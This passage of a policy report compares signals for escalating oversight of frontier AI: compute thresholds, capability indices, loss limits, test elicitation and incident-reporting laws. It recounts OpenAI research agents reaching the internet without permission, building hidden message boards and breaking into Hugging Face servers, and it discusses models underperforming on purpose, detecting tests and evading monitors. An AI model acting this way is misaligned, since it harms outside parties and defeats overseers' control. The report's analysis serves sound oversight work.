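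A developer can tell from its own records whether it has crossed a fixed compute threshold. To check a relative threshold, it also needs to know how much compute its competitors have used, which laboratories seldom publish. The regulator would have to collect confidential totals and announce the current threshold, which is feasible but makes compute a less simple signal.

Erben and colleagues ask whether policymakers want to anticipate developments or to catch every model that reaches a certain capability. A relative threshold suits the first aim. The second requires a threshold that falls as methods improve. One way to achieve this is to set the threshold in effective compute, which is the actual number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. The model with 2.8 × 10^24 operations and a 36-fold gain would then count as a 10^26 model. Heim and Koessler regard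 effective compute as a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. The efficiency factor differs between companies, depends on methods they keep secret, and takes expensive experiments to establish.

### Small developers

Lowering the threshold also faces political opposition. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as President Trump's adviser on AI, objected to a threshold of 10^25 in October 2026. Critics often say that low thresholds would burden start-ups. The usual reply is that a compute threshold exempts small developers more reliably than most signals do, because reaching a high total is expensive. On the assumptions used above for 10^26, the final training run for a 10^25 model costs about $14 million, excluding salaries, data and failed attempts. A company that can pay for that can also afford to notify a regulator, though it might not be able to afford an annual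 audit.

A fixed compute threshold spares smaller developers less well over time. As chips improve, each operation costs less, and Heim and Koessler expect the threshold to reach a growing number of less wealthy developers. Lower-precision arithmetic has the same effect, because it is faster but a plain count of operations treats 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, compared with twice as fast on older chips. A small company that adapts someone else's large open model pays for only a small fraction of the total compute, so a rule that counted the whole amount against it would burden the kind of business the threshold is meant to exempt.

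In November 2026, California's government recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, including small developers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature agrees, low compute could no longer exempt a company from oversight altogether, although compute might still determine how much more the largest developers have to do.

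## Capability tests and training loss as signals

Regulators can use training compute to estimate a model's ability, but once the model exists, they can test it instead. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which a model's score is most often the percentage it gets right. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists benchmarks among the Commission's criteria, but it doesn't name any or set threshold scores.

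### A general index

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offer the Commission a way to fill that gap. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, which also published the compute study by Erben and colleagues. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a single number can capture most of the difference between models.

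The first step is to choose benchmarks that cover a range of general abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (hard competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Experts from several disciplines would oversee the choice.

The second step is to weight the scores by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. An invented example with two tests, A and B, shows how it works. Across a group of models, the scores on A have a variance of 200, those on B have a variance of 500, and their covariance is 200:

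> covariance matrix = [200, 200; 200, 500]

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 600, and its eigenvector points in the direction (1, 2), so B gets twice the weight of A. The other eigenvalue is 100, which means that the index captures 600/700, or 86%, of the variation:

> index = (1/3) × A + (2/3) × B

In the third step, the authority picks a reference model, whose index becomes the threshold. This choice is as much legal and political as technical. The table compares two models with a reference model. The last column repeats the calculation after dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation, as statisticians often do to stop the test with the widest spread from dominating.

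| Model | Test A | Test B | Plain average | Index | Index after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 78 | 60 | 69 | 66 | 71.0 |
| X | 84 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 72.4 |
| Y | 72 | 66 | 69 | 68 | 69.7 |

On the first index, Y has high-impact capabilities and X does not. Rescaling reverses both results, and the plain average does not distinguish between the models. The choice matters only for models close to the reference, but the developers of those models will contest the result legally. If the Commission adopts an index of this kind, it should fix the rescaling rule in the legal text.

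The fourth step is to revise the whole procedure every six months. This schedule has turned out to be about right, although it looked demanding in 2025. Leading models have since come close to the ceiling on all four suggested benchmarks. Google reported a score of about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA-diamond as early as November 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a similar rise on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

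When every leading model scores between 95% and 98% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Principal component analysis on raw scores gives such a test almost no weight. Rescaling the scores first is worse, because it stretches the noise until it looks like a real difference.

Replacing a worn-out benchmark creates another difficulty, since 66 on the old index and 66 on the new one are different achievements. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built on the work of Ho and colleagues, gets round this with item response theory, a technique from school examinations. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark:

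> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The scale carries over to new tests as long as some models have scores on both the old and new ones.

The estimates still have wide margins. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A legal threshold of 155 would fall inside that range, so nobody could say with confidence which side the model was on. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch's estimate that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year. The range for this model therefore spans about five months of progress at the frontier, nearly as long as the interval between revisions.

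A general index suits the AI Act because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It is less suited to finding a specific danger. A model a small team trained on biological data could be mediocre at mathematics and programming, score well below the reference, and still be the one a biosecurity official would most want to examine.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

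AI companies have mostly defined thresholds for particular dangerous abilities instead. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that these were the most common kind of threshold in company safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. The Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it was describing its own members' practice.

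Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its equivalent thresholds critical capability levels.

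Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company should, in principle, set its capability thresholds by starting from an acceptable level of risk, as other industries do. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most one failure that would prevent a safe landing per billion flight-hours. The company would then work out which capabilities push the risk past the acceptable level and make those its thresholds.

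Deriving a capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk is hard for AI, as a hypothetical example shows. If a government accepts at most one extra successful biological attack in a thousand years, and 20 groups attempt one each year, a model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.005 percentage points (0.001 / 20). No experiment could detect so small a change, and nobody knows the real number of groups. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use these estimates to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the thresholds.

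Testing for a dangerous ability also takes more work than running a benchmark. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations, in which novices attempt a harmless version of the key steps in an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in success rates is the model's contribution. If 10 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 16 of 40 with it, the measured gain is 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the true gain could be zero or as high as 35 points. With 400 people in each group, the range narrows to between 9 and 21 points, but the test takes ten times the effort, and the developer may replace the model within months.

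Full assessments are slow, so companies have needed a preliminary trigger to decide when a model has changed enough to test again. Their early frameworks used growth in effective compute, and two of them added a limit on elapsed time. The last column of the table converts the compute multiples into months, again assuming that the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold.

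| Framework | Test again after growth in effective compute of | Or after | Months to reach the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | no time limit | 2.6 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6.8 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4-fold | 6 months of post-training improvements | 5.2 |

On these assumptions, the time limit would have come first at Google DeepMind, and the two would have come at nearly the same time at Anthropic. All three companies have since rewritten these documents. OpenAI's 2025 version replaced the doubling rule with a list of events, such as a new frontier model or a significant change in how people can use an existing one.

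A time limit is crude, but unlike a compute trigger, it still requires a new test when a developer makes a model more dangerous through better post-training or better tools without a measurable increase in compute. A regulator could copy the idea with little effort, since a date is even easier to verify than a chip count.

The thresholds themselves would be harder for a regulator to copy, because each company words its own. Two models may be equally good at helping a novice, yet only one may cross its developer's threshold. A public trigger would need one definition and one test procedure for all companies, and none of the laws described earlier provides both.

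### Pretraining loss

Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a signal between compute and capability. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to set limits on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should adopt perplexity, another way of expressing loss, as a metric they could compare with one another.

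To calculate it, a developer runs the model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens:

> log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (sum of ln p)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

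Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would require progress such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. In this report's terms, a low loss would be the signal and a halt the escalation.

A limit on loss still applies when better algorithms make a compute threshold out of date, because those algorithms also lower the loss. Loss is also available as soon as pretraining ends, before most of the tests described above can begin. Anthropic's Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

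Pretraining loss has also been falling quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the faster fall.

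Loss per token can mislead when comparing companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token without any gain in ability. Suppose one company's model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, while another's splits it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.625. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well. But a rule that stops training when loss falls below 0.70 per token would stop only the second. Dividing by characters instead of tokens easily fixes this, provided that everyone also uses the same text. In this example, both models would have a loss of 0.20 per character.

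Kaplan's reply on 4 December raised more serious problems. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

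Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3. If models scoring 140 or more warrant escalation, that limit wrongly escalates GPT-4.5, misses o1 and o3, and correctly classifies only GPT-4o, which it does not escalate. The o1 and o3 models outscored GPT-4o because of reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, with three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses.

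Outsiders cannot check these scores. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group, Anthropic added its own private benchmarks to the index, and its results are not directly comparable with the public ones. But the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's scores. OpenAI's curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz notes, but few people who used both models would call them equally capable.

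Ivanov measured the same effect on 19 open-weight reasoning models, using a loss metric that does not depend on how a model divides text. At a fixed loss, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. If this carries over to the leading laboratories, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a cap left developers with no other way to improve.

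Kaplan's examples come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving, so any difference in ability had to come from something else. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so loss may rank 2026 models better than it ranked those of 2024 and 2025. However, a limit would give developers a reason to go back to improving models by means other than pretraining.

Kaplan also objects that developers could cheat without giving up much. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite too, though the model could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but auditors would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Staying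 under a compute threshold usually makes a developer's model less capable, while evading a loss limit may barely affect it.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit counting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

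Kaplan would keep loss and track three more things alongside it:

- general capability after all training is complete, on a scale such as the Epoch index
- the model's ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Independent auditors working inside the laboratories would verify the figures. The last measure shows why this would be necessary. METR examined it with access to company data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public can read the conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning.

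Larsen and colleagues agree with many of the objections but still favour a loss limit as part of a larger scheme, with a third party to judge compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large runs. A company that later broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly.

Pachocki had asked for perplexity "and other measurements" from the start and named advances outside pretraining as a weakness, so the two chief scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Kaplan observes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum ability but not its maximum. A low loss can therefore be a reason for a regulator to escalate a model, but a high loss is never a reason to clear one.

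### One model, two scores

Tests taken after training avoid this problem, but their results depend on how the tester runs them. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Both figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A rule that escalated every model scoring above 75% would apply to Astra in the adapted setup but not in the standard one.

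The setup also changes the models' ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to another of Mowshowitz's reviews that month. If everyone used that setup, the 75% rule would escalate Fable but not Astra.

The gap comes from elicitation, the work of getting a model to do its best. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) counts improvements from better prompts, tools and scaffolds as elicitation. A scaffold is the surrounding software that lets a model act over many steps. The paper made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on the same three tests, because a single forecast would have left out one of the main causes of the result.

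A standard test setup is fair to developers and makes scores comparable from year to year. For a safety trigger, though, the relevant score is the one a determined user could reach, and attackers can use other setups. It would be reasonable to require both the standard score, for comparison, and the best score anyone has obtained, for deciding whether to escalate. Because testers can always try harder to raise the best score, a rule would have to state how much effort is enough, for example in staff time and computing budget.

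Test scores also vary by chance. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and a model whose true success rate is 73% would score below 70% on about one in six sets of that size. If a developer could test the model on three different sets and report only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below 70% would be about 42%. A rule with a cut-off therefore also needs to fix the number of attempts in advance and specify how the results will be handled.

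Even hard tests can saturate. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the revised version and that Epoch has declared the tier saturated. Within 14 months, the test had become nearly useless for ranking the leading models. If a legislature had written a 50% cut-off into a bill at the launch, every leading model might have passed it before the law took effect.

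A regulator can still use a saturated test to establish that a model has passed a fixed level, but not to set an upper bound showing that the model's abilities stop short of dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releases partly by such bounds. One remedy it considers is to test models on problems that nobody has solved. These have no answer key and no apparent ceiling, but a score on them would be hard to turn into a legal threshold, because nobody knows beforehand how difficult each problem is.

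### When a model fails

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do it. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts, given it too little time or left out a tool that a real attacker would have.

The failure may also be deliberate. A developer close to a threshold has a commercial interest in a low score, and the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues includes measures against strategic underperformance. The model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. Outside testers can reduce both problems by running the tests themselves, comparing results across related tasks, and training the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not reach. These steps still do not guarantee that the tests will show the model's full capability.

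How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on the test's sensitivity. Suppose that, before testing, a regulator puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 20%, and that the test never flags a model without it. If s is the probability that the test reveals the ability when it is there, then after a failure:

> P(dangerous | failed) = 0.2 × (1 − s) / (0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8)

| Sensitivity of the test | Chance of danger after a failed test |
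|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% |

A thorough test lowers the estimate from 20% to about 2%, while a careless one barely changes it, although the two reports may look identical. Repeating the careless test helps less than one would expect, because the same bad prompt or missing tool spoils every attempt.

Failures on easier tasks are more informative. If a model cannot complete even the early steps of a process, better prompting is unlikely to get it to the end, whereas a model that completes nine steps out of ten may need only slightly better tools. The regulator should therefore see results for the intermediate steps as well as the final result.

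In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons assistance, but it could no longer rule that out. Requiring protections when the developer is unsure makes sense if a missed case could kill many people. But as tests saturate and developers can rule out less, this rule will require stronger protections for more and more models, including some that a better test would have shown to be below the threshold.

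## Incidents and number of users as signals

A model may fail a test of something it can do, but an incident shows what the model can do because it has already done it outside the test. Regulators could use incidents as a signal, but the law first has to specify which ones count and how soon a developer must report them.

### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

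- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

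The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee counted the 15 days from the incident itself. Under that reading, the deadline could pass before the developer discovers the incident.

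AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that New York and Illinois have also enacted. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined incidents much more broadly than California did. Its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments brought the law close to California's wording but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

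The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the words of Article 55 that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out, covers events that lead directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
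- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that companies have criticised many of these terms as vague. The Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifies the deadlines. It also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not name.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for first report |
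|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination |
| EU Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
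| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved.

Most of these definitions require harm to have already occurred. This reduces disputes and false escalations, but reports arrive only after the damage. A near-miss definition, like the one in New York's original bill, covers events that could have caused serious harm but did not. It produces more and earlier reports, but someone has to judge what might have happened. A loss-of-control definition depends only on whether the model acted outside the limits its developer set. SB 53 includes loss of control, but that part of its definition covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury.

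### The Hugging Face case

The best test of these definitions so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than it applies to released products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on such tasks began looking for answers elsewhere. They also shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside an internal software service.

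| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the software service fails |
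| 8 July | Agents rebuild the message board on the repaired service |
| 11–12 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and collect credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

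The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which also reports the June alert. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it made its announcement. Hugging Face therefore found the intrusion and told the authorities before OpenAI knew of it.

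OpenAI took 55 days from the first unauthorised internet access to connect its agents with the breach. Some employees had seen part of the problem in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so it is hard to date OpenAI's "discovery" of the incident. A 15-day reporting deadline counted from the end of May would have passed almost four weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But nobody had been harmed by then, so only a rule covering near misses would have required a report. Even that rule might not have produced one, since the staff who saw the June alert did not think it serious enough to stop the evaluation.

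### What the authorities did

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The agents had not killed or injured anyone. They had certainly bypassed OpenAI's controls, but it was arguable whether they had used "deceptive techniques" and whether they had shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law.

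The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the case as an incident because a malfunction led directly to an attack on another company's infrastructure. Software, rather than an official, writes the monitor's explanations. Still, the event meets an ordinary harm-based definition of an incident but not the one in California's SB 53, which is awkward for the law.

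California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first yearly report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. On the state's reading of the law, that report need not include the Hugging Face case, the year's best-known AI incident. Ziosi and colleagues advise California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case suggests that the definition of a critical safety incident needs more attention than the deadline.

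State attorneys general relied on other powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and several others asked the company to preserve documents. California's attorney general also sent a subpoena (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He then sued on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). California therefore sued over an incident that was too minor for a confidential report under its own law, SB 53.

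In Europe, OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It filed no formal report on two other events, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, agents had used a German-language website as a message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents tried in May to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a public software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported, and infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

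The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August, after the breach. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) describes how few staff the Commission's evaluation unit has. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Anthropic's case involved a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

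### Does EU law cover a research model?

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the hack therefore probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. The definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used only for research before release, and a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market.

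The simpler of two replies is that a second model took part. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Digital SME, a European association of small technology companies, points out that Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the research model had acted alone, Sol could not have brought the incident under the Act.

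The other reply is that the exemption does not extend that far. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent on another company's servers is plainly operating in such conditions. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, answered that this did not give companies legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption, and he wants the Act changed if that reading is too broad.

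The second reply makes sense as policy, since the most demanding tests of dangerous abilities happen before release. It is weaker as a reading of the text, because "real-world testing" suggests something a developer does on purpose, and OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, lawyers can reasonably argue either side when a developer's unreleased model escapes.

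California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training rather than its release, so an incident involving a research model can still be reported, but only if it meets the law's narrow definition of harm. Europe's rules list more kinds of harm, but it is doubtful whether they cover unreleased models. An incident trigger for cases like this one would need SB 53's scope and a definition of harm closer to Europe's.

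### What a clean record proves

Serious incidents are rare, so a regulator will usually be looking at a record with none. Suppose each deployment of a model, meaning one organisation's use of it over a set period, has the same independent probability p of a serious incident. The chance of seeing none in n deployments is:

> P(no incidents) = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

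> upper bound ≈ 3/n

Even 300 deployments without an incident are compatible with an incident rate of 1%. A developer would need about 30,000 deployments without an incident to lower the upper bound on that rate to 1 in 10,000. Observing one or two incidents does not narrow the range of plausible rates much either.

| Serious incidents in 300 deployments | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
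| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The deployments also have to be comparable. Three hundred companies that use a model to summarise documents provide almost no evidence about what it will do with a command line and internet access. A new version of the model, or a change in its safeguards, also makes the old record weaker evidence. If 1 in 1,000 deployments leads to a serious incident and a developer adds 50 deployments a month, the first serious incident will take 20 months on average, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

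For these reasons, a lack of incidents should rarely lower a model's level of scrutiny. A single serious incident can justify raising it, because it proves that the model had the ability and that the safeguards failed. The Hugging Face breach was better evidence of hacking ability than any ExploitGym score. Compute would not have singled out the model responsible, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to Sol.

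### Why raw counts mislead

Incidents also increase with use. If a model with 100 million users has 20 incidents in a year and one with a million users has 2, the less popular model has ten times the rate per user. A rule that triggered closer oversight at 10 incidents would apply only to the more popular model. That may be right if the aim is to reduce total harm, but not if it is to find the more dangerous model. To compare rates, a regulator needs the number of users or, better still, the hours that agents worked.

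Differences in diligence are harder to correct, because the number of reports depends on how much the developer finds and discloses:

> reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

In a hypothetical case, one laboratory has 20 incidents, detects 90% of them and reports all 18 that it finds. Another has 60 incidents, detects 10% of them and reports all 6. A threshold of 10 reports would trigger closer oversight of the first laboratory but not the second, even though the second has three times as many incidents.

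Detection is hard even for a laboratory that tries. Küsters observes that a monitor has no usable hit rate when a warning sign is spread across millions of agent runs, which is the base-rate problem. If 10 runs in 10 million are dangerous, a monitor that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. After the breach, OpenAI searched its records again with monitors it had improved with hindsight. In September it published further cases of misbehaviour, and much of that rise in the known total came from the closer search.

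California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a company might prefer not to look for incidents. The state says OpenAI has acknowledged 80 incidents in which it lost control of its models, according to Talk Fuse's *California sues OpenAI over alleged safety failures and seeks reforms* (2026). That many incidents may well be evidence of poor safeguards, and a prosecutor can hardly ignore an admission. But a rival that kept worse records would have given the state a smaller number to cite. OpenAI was not fully candid either, since outsiders had to reveal the RubyGems episode.

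A regulator can reduce this problem by having someone else search the same records. Suppose a developer finds 30 incidents in a sample of runs, while independent auditors find 20, of which 12 are also on the developer's list. The developer has found 12 of the auditors' 20, or 60%, so its 30 incidents suggest a true total of about 50:

> estimated total = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

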